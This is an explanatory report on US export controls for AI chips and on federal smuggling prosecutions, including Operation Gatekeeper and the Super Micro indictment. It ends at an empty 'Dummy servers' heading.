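# How AI chips get around export controls, with cases of suspended controls and autonomous intrusion into AI infrastructure

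## What the export controls cover and how they are meant to work

Export controls are legal rules that require a government licence before certain goods, software or technology go to certain places, people or uses. Governments have long applied them to weapons and nuclear equipment, and since 2022 the United States has also applied them to advanced AI chips, the processors that train and run AI systems. China is the main target. Nvidia, a Californian company, designs most of the chips affected and pays manufacturers in Asia to make them. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the aim as limiting the computing power that companies headquartered in China can obtain for frontier AI models, military and civilian. The controls have only partly worked. *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip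 technology*, in The Korea Times, reports that a black market in Nvidia's advanced chips has grown up since the restrictions began, and that US officials suspect China of finding ways around them.

### Who writes the rules and what they require

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Its authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers exports from the United States, "reexports" from one foreign country to another, and transfers inside a foreign country. The Act also allows BIS to issue a final rule without first giving notice or taking comments (BIS, *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline*, 2026), so controls can appear, change or lapse within days.

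A licence is BIS's permission for an export, a reexport or some other regulated activity. Whether a seller needs one depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and how they will use it. Every controlled item has a classification number. Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090, and related numbers cover the servers and computers that contain them. A "license exception" lets a seller go ahead without applying if the sale meets stated conditions. For other sales that need a licence, the seller must apply, and the application must give the total computing power of the chips, according to the copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile.

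The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then judges the application under a published review policy. Under a "presumption of denial", BIS refuses the license unless the applicant can show why it should be granted. Under a "presumption of approval", BIS grants the license unless it finds a reason to refuse, and under case-by-case review there is no presumption either way. A change in review policy can therefore open or close a market without any change to the list of controlled chips. For example, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some chip sales to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

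Many of the rules depend on what the exporter knows, and the EAR define "knowledge" broadly, to include awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen as well as certainty. Bureau of Industry and Security officials may infer that awareness from a person's conscious disregard of known facts or wilful effort to avoid learning them. For example, a distributor might receive an order for several hundred AI servers from a trading company that is six months old, owns no data centre and wants delivery to a freight forwarder. Even if nobody has mentioned China, the distributor may still have "knowledge" in the legal sense if it knew facts that made a Chinese destination highly probable and chose not to ask.

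Criminal liability also requires "willfulness", which means roughly that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful, according to NYU Compliance & Enforcement, a legal blog. The same shipment can therefore lead to a civil penalty for a careless seller and a prosecution of the person who lied to that seller. If prosecutors cannot show what anyone intended, it can support only the civil penalty.

### The Entity List and the foreign direct product rule

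The Entity List, which comes up throughout the cases, is BIS's list of named foreign parties that may not receive controlled items without a licence. Because it applies to the buyer, it can block a sale that the rules for the chip's destination would otherwise allow. In October 2023, alongside the chip rules, BIS added 13 entities to the list for their work on AI and integrated circuits, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) recounts. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025), BIS warned foreign companies in May 2025 that they could be added to the list if they trained AI models for Chinese-headquartered firms and those models could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

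The list identifies companies by name, so a listed company can evade it by buying through a subsidiary or a newly registered firm, which the seller's screening software will not match. A BIS rule of September 2025 would have extended the restrictions to foreign firms owned 50% or more by listed parties, but BIS suspended it within weeks, as Lowenstein Sandler's *One-Year Suspension Of End-User Controls For Affiliates Of Listed Entities* (2025) describes.

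Most advanced AI chips never pass through the United States, so the US controls them through the foreign direct product rule. A chip made in Taiwan and shipped to Shanghai would ordinarily be a matter for Taiwan and China. Under this rule, however, goods made abroad come under US export control if they are the direct product of specified US technology or software, or of a plant that depends on equipment made with it. The rule covers nearly every advanced chip because chipmaking relies so heavily on US design software and machinery. BIS created new versions of the rule for chips and supercomputers in 2022 and widened the chip version in 2023. According to Morrison Foerster, the chip version now applies to destinations worldwide.

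That reach extends to foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs. A foundry may not know who is behind a design, so since January 2025 BIS has required any foundry or packaging company that wants to ship an advanced logic chip to presume that it is a restricted data-centre chip. The company can overcome the presumption with a statement of the chip's performance from an approved or authorised designer, or with an attestation from the foundry or an approved packaging company that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. That limit rises in later years for chips without high-bandwidth memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) sets out these rules, under which an assurance from the end user is not enough.

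### How the chip controls grew, 2022 to 2023

The Korea Times dates the first restrictions on selling Nvidia's high-end chips to China to August 2022. The general rules followed on 7 October in the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which took effect in stages over that month. BIS restricted chipmaking equipment, advanced chips and supercomputers, and it required licences for "U.S. persons", wherever they were, who supported the development or production of certain chips in China. It also issued a temporary general licence that let factories in China keep making certain items for customers elsewhere, which reduced the disruption to supply chains.

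The 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it combined high processing performance with high "interconnect bandwidth", the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. A designer could therefore slow the connections, keep the processing speed and sell the chip legally in China. Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) reports that over the following year BIS also saw Chinese entities use third countries to divert or gain access to restricted items.

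The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded on 17 October 2023 with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which changed the definition of a restricted chip. The chip provisions took effect a month later. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023) sets out the changes. The new definition dropped interconnect bandwidth and added a measure called performance density. BIS also extended the licence requirement from China and Macau to many other countries, including the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Vietnam and Kazakhstan. Applications for countries under a US arms embargo, including China, faced a presumption of denial, while applications for most of the others had a presumption of approval.

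The 2023 rule also required sellers, from 17 November of that year, to get a licence to supply advanced chips to any firm with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the firm itself was located. The Bureau of Industry and Security restated this requirement in May 2026, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), because exporters had asked whether it still applied.

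The 2023 list did not include Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia or Thailand. Under the new country rules, a seller needed no licence to ship to a local company in these countries if the company had no Chinese parent and the seller did not know of a prohibited user or use. Much of the trade that investigators later examined went through such companies.

### How the rules measure a chip

The main measure is total processing performance, or TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines it as:

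TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

"MacTOPS" is the chip's theoretical peak speed in trillions of multiply-accumulate computations a second. Each computation multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Data sheets count this as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. In practice, TPP is the data sheet's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits. A chip can usually do about twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones, so multiplying by the bit length puts the two on one scale. In the rule's own example, a chip that does 300 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, or 600 trillion at 8 bits, has a TPP of 4,800 either way. If a chip's TPP differs between bit lengths, the highest value counts. The speed must also be the one for "dense" calculation, not the higher one manufacturers can advertise when the chip skips zeros.

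Performance density is TPP divided by the area in square millimetres of the chip's logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing. Only dies made with modern non-planar transistors count towards that area. The measure guards against buyers acquiring many small chips that together do the work of a forbidden large one. A chip falls under 3A090 if it meets the conditions in any row of this table.

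| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a.1 | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b.1 | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

These thresholds come from the February 2025 text. The April 2026 amendment to the same entry only moved a deadline for chip designers. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres are exempt if their TPP is below 4,800, which covers most gaming hardware. Data-centre chips in the two "b" rows fall in what Mondaq calls a grey zone, where a seller may have to notify BIS beforehand and might later need a licence.

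Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used in AI data centres, performs about 989 trillion dense 16-bit operations a second. Multiplying that by 16 gives a TPP of about 15,800, and the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) puts it at 15,832. This is more than three times the 4,800 limit, so the chip is restricted whatever its size. Its die area is usually given as 814 square millimetres, which makes its density about 19.4. If a designer split the H100 into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of around 3,960, below the 4,800 limit, but its density would still be about 19.4, so it would be restricted under row a.2. To lower the density, the designer would have to spread the same computing power over more silicon, which costs money.

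Nvidia built the H20 for China after the 2023 rule. It does about 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 2,370, roughly 1% below the 2,400 at which row b.1 begins. Row b.2 begins at 1,600, so the H20 avoids it only if its density is below 3.2, which requires a die larger than about 740 square millimetres. If the H20 uses the same 814-square-millimetre die as the H100, as is generally assumed, its density is about 2.9 and it falls outside that row too. These margins strongly suggest that Nvidia designed the chip to fit the rule. The government later required a licence for the H20 anyway.

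### Why the rules are hard to police

BIS decides whether to license a shipment before it leaves, relying on what the parties say about the buyer and the intended use. The chip then works for years, keeps much of its value, fits in an ordinary crate and works just as well for a second owner. Under US law, reexporting the chip or transferring it within a country can require a new licence, but BIS can enforce this only if it learns that the chip has moved. It can carry out an end-use check, which is an inspection to confirm that exported goods are in the declared location and are being used as declared, but this requires access to the site and usually the host government's cooperation.

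Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, also argues, from an engineering perspective, that the controls work only if someone can verify who is using a chip after its sale, detect diversion (movement to an unauthorised destination, user or use) and stop restricted parties from getting equivalent computing power through cloud services or large numbers of weaker chips. Ansari judges that the controls themselves provide none of these capabilities. That seems right, and it explains why so much of the later evidence comes from informers, customs papers and intercepted messages, and so little from the chips.

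BIS also cannot count on other countries' laws to back its controls. US licensing rules are not part of Chinese law, so a buyer in China commits no offence there just by receiving a chip without a US licence. Friendly governments may not enforce the rules either. According to The Korea Times, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that his country does not enforce US export controls, though it does not want companies to use it to evade them. The legal risk therefore falls mostly on sellers and middlemen within reach of US courts, and a buyer who loses one supplier can look for another.

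Some routes involve more concealment than others. Smugglers ship chips directly to China under false labels or papers. Others order whole servers for a third country and send them on (transshipment). Companies abroad also buy chips openly, in which case the issue is who owns the company or who will use the machines. Chinese designers can have their own chips made at a foreign foundry through a front company that hides the real customer. A Chinese firm can also rent time on chips in someone else's data centre without moving any hardware. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) describes this as a gap in the earlier controls, and BIS moved to restrict it in November 2026.

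### What the evidence can establish

No single kind of record covers all of these routes. Court files give the most detail, including invoices, messages and false labels, but only about people whom investigators caught. Company filings and trade records can show that a firm bought chips and who owned the firm on paper, but often not where the chips ended up. National totals can only be estimated, and the estimates are only as good as their assumptions about activity that nobody observed. A technical test shows whether a method of locating chips works under the conditions the testers chose. Enforcement figures measure what agencies did, so a rise in seizures may reflect more smuggling, more inspectors or both.

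The legal status of an accusation matters just as much. A charge is the government's claim. An indictment means a grand jury found probable cause after hearing essentially only the prosecution's side, and the defendant is still presumed innocent. A guilty plea is an admission in court to particular offences, and it leads to a conviction without a trial. The plea is strong evidence of those offences, weaker evidence of anything else in the charging papers, and weaker still against people who did not plead guilty, because the defendant may be bargaining for a lighter sentence. A conviction after trial means that a jury, or sometimes a judge, found every element of the offence proved beyond reasonable doubt.

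A committee of officials from several departments can add a party to the Entity List, without going to court, if it finds reasonable cause to believe that the party has acted, or may act, against US national security or foreign policy interests. The party gets no hearing beforehand, though it can ask for removal later, and much of the supporting material stays secret. A listing is therefore good evidence of what the US government believes about a company, but considerably weaker evidence that the company broke the law.

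## What US court cases show about chips bought in the United States

A company does not need an export licence to sell AI chips to a customer inside the United States, because the goods are not leaving the country. The customer usually does not need one either to send them on to a local company in Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand. Someone who wants to supply a Chinese buyer may therefore be able to evade the export controls by lying to the seller about who will use the chips, and to the US government about what the crates hold or where they will end up. Since August 2025, federal prosecutors have accused at least five groups of doing or planning this.

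The best documented case is Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation in Texas. The Texas public broadcaster KEDT (2025) reported that it became public on 8 December 2025, when a federal court in Houston unsealed the records.

### Operation Gatekeeper: buying the chips

Alan Hao Hsu, a businessman from Missouri City, near Houston, owned Hao Global LLC, which Click2Houston's *Sugar Land man pleads guilty to smuggling AI computer chips to China* (2025) calls a shell company. On 10 October 2025, he and the company pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export activities, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. The facts in his plea agreement are the best-established part of the record because Hsu admitted them.

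The Wire China, a magazine that covers Chinese business, used the agreement and other court papers to reconstruct the purchases. Hsu agreed to buy more than 7,000 Nvidia H100 and H200 chips for about $160 million from Lenovo, a computer maker with headquarters in Beijing and North Carolina. The H200 is a later version of the H100 with more memory. Two Chinese companies supplied the money, paying Hao Global through intermediaries in Thailand, Singapore, Malaysia, China and Taiwan.

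In the first deal, in October 2024, Hao Global bought 60 H100 baseboards, circuit boards that each connect up to eight chips, for $10.8 million. Hsu told Lenovo's compliance staff that a customer in the United States would use them, but the real buyer was a company in Shenzhen. In November a courier collected the boards from Lenovo's distribution centre in North Carolina, took them to New York and flew them to Singapore and then Hong Kong.

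The second buyer was Fortune Global, a Hong Kong logistics company. The Wire China found signs that a Shenzhen company, Shengda, controls it. Someone used a Shengda email address to set up Fortune Global's website, and one of Fortune Global's suppliers described it in regulatory filings as a Shengda subsidiary. On 15 January 2025 Fortune Global wired $1.5 million to Hao Global. Two days later Hsu paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit on a $55.6 million order for 300 baseboards, which held 800 H100s and 1,600 H200s. This time he named an AI company in Thailand as the end user.

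Hsu tried to export the first 32 of these boards through Atlanta in February, but BIS agents intercepted them. The shipping information was wrong and misclassified the goods, according to CyberScoop's *As White House moves to send AI chips to China, Trump's DOJ*.

Nothing in the court documents indicates that Lenovo took part in the scheme. The company told The Wire China that this was an ordinary domestic sale to a customer who had falsified his identity, paperwork and compliance assurances. Erich Grunewald, who studies chip smuggling at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, asked in the same article whether Lenovo should have checked more carefully. The question is fair because a small company was ordering $160 million of AI hardware, but the criminal case does not depend on the answer, which is not in the public documents.

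### Relabelling, and a payment to the government

Most of what follows comes from sworn statements by two BIS special agents. Fox (2025), in *Criminal Complaint*, writes about Benlin Yuan, a Virginia executive, and O'Neill (2025), in *Criminal Complaint*, writes about Fanyue Gong, who owned a technology company in Brooklyn. Agents write such statements to persuade a judge that there is probable cause for an arrest, so the account is mainly the government's. Yuan and Gong have both pleaded not guilty.

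After the seizure in Atlanta, Hsu began sending chips to warehouses around New York City. O'Neill alleges that Gong hired workers, known as "engineers", supposedly to test the goods but actually to cover Nvidia's labels with new ones bearing the name "Sandkyan", a brand that agents could find no trace of. Gong allegedly assigned the work in a 20-to-30-person group chat with a title that translates as "stick labels in warehouses", and paid one worker in cash or by cheque. The shipping papers described the chips as generic computer parts.

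Investigators found five instances of this relabelling, according to The Wire China, and they say the disguised goods went to Canada and probably on to China. Some of that is inference, as with one shipment in March 2025. Agents found a document naming the Hong Kong logistics company as the recipient, but they had not seen inside the boxes. They concluded that the boxes held Nvidia chips because the false description matched the one on other shipments.

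Agents learned of the New Jersey warehouse on 10 May 2025 and that day interviewed a representative of the American logistics company that leased it, who said that 14 pallets were there and 26 more were on the way. Two days later a Mandarin-speaking undercover agent spent about an hour in the warehouse and watched two workers change the labels. One worker told him that the change was for "export purposes" and that they had better not discuss it further. On 13 May agents removed the goods, which were worth more than $30 million. Papers in the warehouse pointed to a retailer in Massachusetts as another source, so not all of the goods had come through Hsu.

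The people waiting for the chips thought the undercover agent had stolen them. According to Fox, a man connected with the Hong Kong company offered the agent $1 million to return the chips if his side could inspect them first. Yuan ran the American subsidiary of Asiacom, a Beijing data-centre company. He allegedly arranged for six inspectors, at least four of them his own employees, and he replied "Alright" when a contact asked him to make sure they did not mention China.

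On 27 May the inspectors opened every box and checked the contents against a list while agents watched. The buyers then sent the $1 million to a Houston bank account that the US government had set up to receive it, though the government already held the chips. When three trucks came for the goods the next morning, BIS agents openly detained them.

Fox alleges that Yuan and his colleagues then discussed what to tell BIS, including a story in which Yuan's company was the customer. According to one planning document that Fox quotes, another company in the story was a shell and could not withstand close scrutiny.

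Meanwhile, an informant employed at Yuan's company told the agents about 85 older A100 chips in its Virginia office. The agents followed the chips to another New Jersey warehouse. They detained the shipment in June, before its booked flight to Taiwan, and valued it at about $663,000.

### The figures, the charges and the outcome

The Justice Department says Hsu and others "exported and attempted to export" at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips. Fox puts Hao Global's purchases from its main supplier at $60 million or more, and agents stopped some of those goods before they left the country. The chips that reached China through Hsu were therefore probably worth well below $160 million, but the public papers give no total. The department also says that Hsu and his company received more than $50 million in wire transfers that originated in China, and that the government seized more than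 $50 million in Nvidia products and cash.

Hsu faced up to ten years in prison, and Hao Global faced a fine of up to twice its gross gain from the offence. A Houston version of the Department of Justice's announcement, *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*, gives 18 February 2026 as the sentencing date. A Wire China article from the start of March does not mention a sentence. Prosecutors charged Yuan with conspiring to violate the Export Control Reform Act, which carries up to 20 years in prison, and Gong with conspiring to smuggle goods, which carries up to ten. In March both men were awaiting a jury trial in Houston.

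Their trials are likely to depend on what each man knew. The worker who described Gong's operation told agents that Gong had never explained what the relabelling was for. The worker had guessed from videos about the export rules that "it was not a good thing". Agents had arrested him for entering the country illegally, which gives a defence lawyer an obvious way to challenge his account.

By Fox's account, Yuan joined the conspiracy on 21 May 2025, after agents had taken the chips from the warehouse. Some of his messages are damaging, above all the "Alright", but others are ambiguous. He wrote that the company should work out its reply to the government "based on the facts", and he objected when a contact wanted false labels on the 85 chips in his office. The cooperating employee believed that Yuan was only afraid of attracting suspicion. A jury might agree, or it might conclude that he was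 a manager uneasy about the favours his head office wanted from him.

On the day of the announcement, President Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China, with the US government taking 25% of the proceeds, Axios' *DOJ* reported. Hsu had no licence when he exported the chips, and a later change of policy does not make those exports legal. Elly Rostoum of the Center for European Policy Analysis made a similar point to CyberScoop, adding that nobody can monitor how chips sold on a black market are used. Still, Trump's decision makes it harder for prosecutors to argue that the H100 and H200 are "building blocks of AI superiority", as they had described them.

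### What the other cases add

The Florida case, which the government made public in November 2025, is much smaller. According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li owned Janford Realtor, a company in Tampa that never took part in a property deal. Prosecutors allege that they used it to buy Nvidia chips and send them to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Two shipments between October 2024 and January 2025 carried 400 A100s. These would be worth roughly $3 million at the value agents put on A100s in the Texas case, about $7,800 each. Law enforcement stopped two more shipments, one of ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s and one of 50 H200s. The alleged conspirators received more than $3.89 million from China.

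Prosecutors in that case also charged Brian Raymond, who ran an electronics company in Alabama and allegedly supplied Nvidia chips to Ho and others for export. He faces two counts of violating the Export Control Reform Act, one of smuggling, seven of money laundering and two of conspiracy. Each money-laundering count carries up to 20 years in prison, as much as an export violation, and prosecutors can support it with bank records. The fourth defendant, Jing Chen, was in the country on a student visa. All of these were allegations when the government announced the arrests.

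The Los Angeles case came first, in August 2025, and covers the longest period. Prosecutors accused Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, both 28, of exporting chips to China without licences through their El Monte company, ALX Solutions. The alleged exports ran from October 2022 to July 2025, according to the Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested*, so they began in the same month as the general chip controls. Investigators counted more than 20 shipments, and the chips were worth tens of millions of dollars, according to Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese nationals arrested in the U.S. over GPU smuggling*.

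This case may also have produced a prison sentence. *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme* (Clough, 2026) reports that a federal court in California sentenced a Chinese national on 12 June 2026 to a year and a day for conspiring to export AI chips to China. The defendant was probably Geng or Yang, an inference based on the matching conduct and the fact that the same US Attorney's office announced the sentence. The sentence is far below the 20-year maximum cited in most of these announcements.

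The Earthmade Computer case involves the largest sum of the five cases. On 1 October 2026, agents arrested Greg Lui, the company's owner, near Los Angeles. Prosecutors accuse him of smuggling more than $300 million of servers to China, according to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026). The indictment has three counts, which are conspiracy to violate the export controls, outbound smuggling and conspiracy to launder money. Lui and others allegedly gave manufacturers false papers naming users in Malaysia and Singapore, then had freight forwarders send the servers on to China.

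The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) reports that Lui's side ordered 27 servers with H100 chips from a US manufacturer for about $7.6 million. That is roughly $280,000 each, an ordinary price for such a machine. A packing list showed the servers going from the Los Angeles area to Kuala Lumpur. Soon after, an alleged co-conspirator emailed a Malaysian government official to say that all 27 had gone to China. If the email is genuine, it is strong evidence of where the servers went, but it does not prove what Lui knew when he ordered them. Prosecutors also say Earthmade received more than $176 million in 2024 from two shipment companies in Malaysia.

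Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* dates the smuggling to 2023 and 2024, but the alleged shipments may have continued for longer. According to *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026), the chips in the indictment include Nvidia's RTX 5090, which did not go on sale until January 2025.

Less is public about the case of Matthew Kelly, Stanley Yi Zheng and Tommy Shad English than about the others. TechRepublic's *Banned Nvidia AI Chips Keep Reaching China Despite US Crackdown* (2026), which draws on a report in Fortune, says that prosecutors accuse the three of discussing how to move restricted Nvidia chips to China through front companies. In encrypted messages, Zheng warned Kelly not to mention China because it might draw the US government's attention. The warning bears directly on whether Zheng knew that the plan was unlawful, which is often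 the hardest thing to prove in an export case. But messages about a plan are not evidence that any chips moved. In mid-May 2026, prosecutors had not yet decided on formal charges. A decision was due by June.

### The common pattern, and where the schemes broke down

| Case | Company or cover story | Countries on the way to China | How investigators uncovered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation Gatekeeper | Houston shell company; false users in the US and Thailand | Singapore, Malaysia, probably Canada | Interception in Atlanta, information about a warehouse, undercover agent, cooperating employee |
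| Florida | Tampa company posing as an estate agent | Malaysia, Thailand | Law enforcement stopped the third and fourth shipments |
| Los Angeles | Small company in El Monte | Singapore, Malaysia | Shipping and payment records |
| Earthmade | Computer company; false users in Malaysia and Singapore | Malaysia, Singapore | Bank records and emails |
| Kelly, Zheng and English | Front companies | Unnamed third countries | Encrypted messages |

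The American company is central to the pattern because it gives the seller a domestic customer, or at least a domestic exporter, and makes a purchase funded from China look ordinary. The third country is a destination for which the shipper can claim to need no licence. For his second order, Hsu named a Thai end user instead of a domestic customer. The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case* describes a case in which a Southeast Asian company itself ordered the servers, which are widely believed to be Super Micro's.

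False papers get the goods past the seller and out of the country, but they also leave a record that investigators can search. Fox explains that exporters must file an electronic declaration for any shipment worth $2,500 or more. Once agents knew about the New Jersey warehouse, they could search past declarations for the same false descriptions. They found a series of shipments to Canada going back to March 2025, under the name of a company whose Colorado address was a shared office where nobody had heard of it. The declarations had not stopped those shipments, and became useful only after someone told the agents where to look.

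The timing of discovery therefore matters. In the Texas and Florida cases, agents intercepted part of the hardware in time to keep it out of China. In the Los Angeles and Earthmade cases, as Rajaraman and colleagues point out, investigators reconstructed what had happened from shipping and payment records months or years later. A prosecution at that stage can punish the exporter and may deter others, but the chips are already in use elsewhere. Rajaraman and colleagues have a reason to stress this delay, since they are proposing a device to track chips, but the dates in the charges support their point.

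The Texas case relied heavily on human sources. Grunewald told The Wire China that someone had reported the scheme "out of the goodness of their heart", and he supports a bill in Congress that would pay whistleblowers a share of the penalties. His case for the bill is fairly strong. Warehouse staff, drivers and junior employees see the goods themselves, while the seller and the government mostly see documents, but few of these workers have any reason to risk speaking up.

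### What court files cannot show

Nobody knows what fraction of the trade investigators have caught. Lennart Heim, an independent policy analyst, was struck that the Texas group had worked inside the United States, where law enforcement is more active than in Malaysia or Singapore. "How many more like them are there?" he asked in The Wire China. The court papers in that case suggest there are some, since they describe other suppliers and participants whom prosecutors have not charged.

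The people in the court files may not be typical either. Gong's alleged operation depended on a group chat with more than 20 members, and Yuan's colleagues put their doubts about their own cover story in writing. A smaller, more careful group would be harder to find. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) presents four federal cases as evidence of a single route, with shell companies and false paperwork in each. The cases do resemble each other, but that may be partly because of how investigators search. If they look for odd exports to Malaysia and Singapore, they will mostly find schemes that go through those countries.

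Most of the claims also come from the prosecution. Hsu and his company have admitted their part, and the June 2026 sentence means at least one other defendant has been convicted, but almost everything else is allegation. Fox and O'Neill both state that they wrote only enough to show probable cause and left out much of what they knew. The omitted facts may include some that help the government and some that help the defence.

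The court files contain the least evidence about what happened in China. Many of the Chinese participants appear only as numbered co-conspirators or unnamed companies, and US courts cannot easily reach them. According to the Department of Justice, an FBI official said Lui had allegedly sold hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of technology to the Chinese government, but that claim is untested. The final users in the Texas case are unknown. Heim doubts such schemes could supply the clusters of 100,000 chips or more that frontier AI development needs, though he thinks a few thousand could be useful to research institutes or military users running simulations. Nvidia replied that China has more than enough domestic chips for its military. The company has a commercial interest in saying so, and the court record neither supports nor refutes the claim.

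These court files also omit transfers that prosecutors have not treated as crimes. In November 2026 CBS News reported that Chinese-owned companies in the United States had obtained advanced Nvidia chips, and that some had then leased or sold them to other companies in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). A company that buys chips under its own name from a seller who knows who owns it does not need an invented brand or a false customer, and its purchases appear in corporate records rather than in an indictment.

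## What the server cases in the United States and Taiwan show

Alan Hsu, who did not work for Lenovo, got his chips by lying to the company. In two cases that became public in 2026, one in New York and one in the Taiwanese port city of Keelung, prosecutors accuse people who worked for the suppliers. Both cases concern complete servers, each built around several Nvidia chips.

### Why whole servers, and why insiders

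Nvidia's most powerful chips are of little use on their own. Most come in groups of eight on the kind of baseboard Hsu bought, which still needs ordinary processors, memory, networking and cooling. Super Micro Computer, a Californian manufacturer, combines these parts into finished servers, as Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion* explains. A data centre in China can connect a finished server and start work without having to find a machine that fits a bare baseboard.

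The export rules cover servers as well as chips, so a smuggler gains no legal advantage by removing the chips from a server. Servers are also a convenient way to move a lot of value. According to Focus Taiwan's *Three detained over alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips to Hong Kong*, Taiwanese prosecutors early in their investigation valued Super Micro's AI servers at about NT$10 million ($312,500) each. At that price, 320 servers are worth $100 million.

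Manufacturers watch servers much more closely than loose parts, which is a drawback for smugglers. Each server carries serial numbers, and the manufacturer knows who bought it and may ask where it is. During a shortage, the manufacturer also decides which customers get servers first. Unlike an outsider with forged papers, somebody inside the company can push an order through, vouch for the customer and find out what the compliance department suspects.

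Not every server case involves an insider. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* describes charges against two US citizens, apparently executives of an IT reseller, and a Hong Kong national. Starting in mid-2023, they allegedly conspired to buy servers from a California company, probably Super Micro, and send them to China through Thailand. The defendants may be Kelly, Zheng and English, so listing this as a separate case could count it twice.

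### The Super Micro indictment

Prosecutors in New York filed the main indictment against three men on 17 March 2026, and the court unsealed it two days later. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw helped found Supermicro in 1993 and was a director and senior vice president. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang managed sales from its Taiwan office. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was a contractor whom prosecutors call a broker and "fixer". The indictment does not name the company, but Supermicro's *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) confirmed the men's positions and noted that the company was not a defendant.

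*Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, describes an alleged scheme in which brokers had customers in China who wanted servers. Liaw and Chang told executives of a Southeast Asian company, called Company-1 in the indictment, to order those servers as if for its own use. Super Micro shipped the servers, often assembled in the United States, to its premises in Taiwan and then to Company-1. A logistics firm repacked them there in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Neither Super Micro nor the three men had a licence for this.

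The scheme depended on Company-1 looking like the real user. Prosecutors say the defendants and Company-1's executives wrote false documents to get the orders approved inside Super Micro.

Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million of servers assembled in the United States went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. Prosecutors may have singled out US-assembled machines because one of the charges is conspiracy to smuggle goods out of the United States. They also say that "massive quantities" went to China over the whole period, but don't give a total. Newspapers often describe the full $2.5 billion as smuggled, which is more than the specific amount prosecutors allege.

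The smaller figure, $510 million, would buy about 1,600 servers at the Taiwanese price of $312,500 each, or 13,000 chips at eight per server. The whole $2.5 billion would buy about 8,000 servers, or 64,000 chips. The true numbers are probably lower because some of the servers contained Nvidia's newer, more expensive B200. They are still well above the few thousand chips Lennart Heim had in mind when he discussed the Texas case, but below the 100,000 or more he thought frontier development needed.

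*Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers to China* (Gerut, 2026), a Fortune article, quotes some of the messages in the indictment. In January 2025 the US government announced new AI export restrictions due to start on 13 May. "We need to speed these up before May 13!" Liaw wrote to an executive at Company-1. In March the executive sent Liaw a news story about people accused of smuggling Nvidia chips to China and added, "I'm very concerned Wally." Liaw tried to reassure him and kept asking about orders. In August, when a broker sent Liaw an announcement of more smuggling arrests, Liaw replied with a row of sobbing-face emojis.

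A jury could see some of this as innocent. Any salesman might hurry to deliver an order before a new rule made it harder, and a supplier in this business would reasonably worry about news of smuggling. The executive's alarm is harder to explain if Company-1 was keeping the servers. The defendants, Company-1's executives and the brokers also allegedly discussed in encrypted messages where in China the servers should go, and those messages would be more damaging than the alarm if prosecutors can tie them to Liaw.

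### Dummy servers

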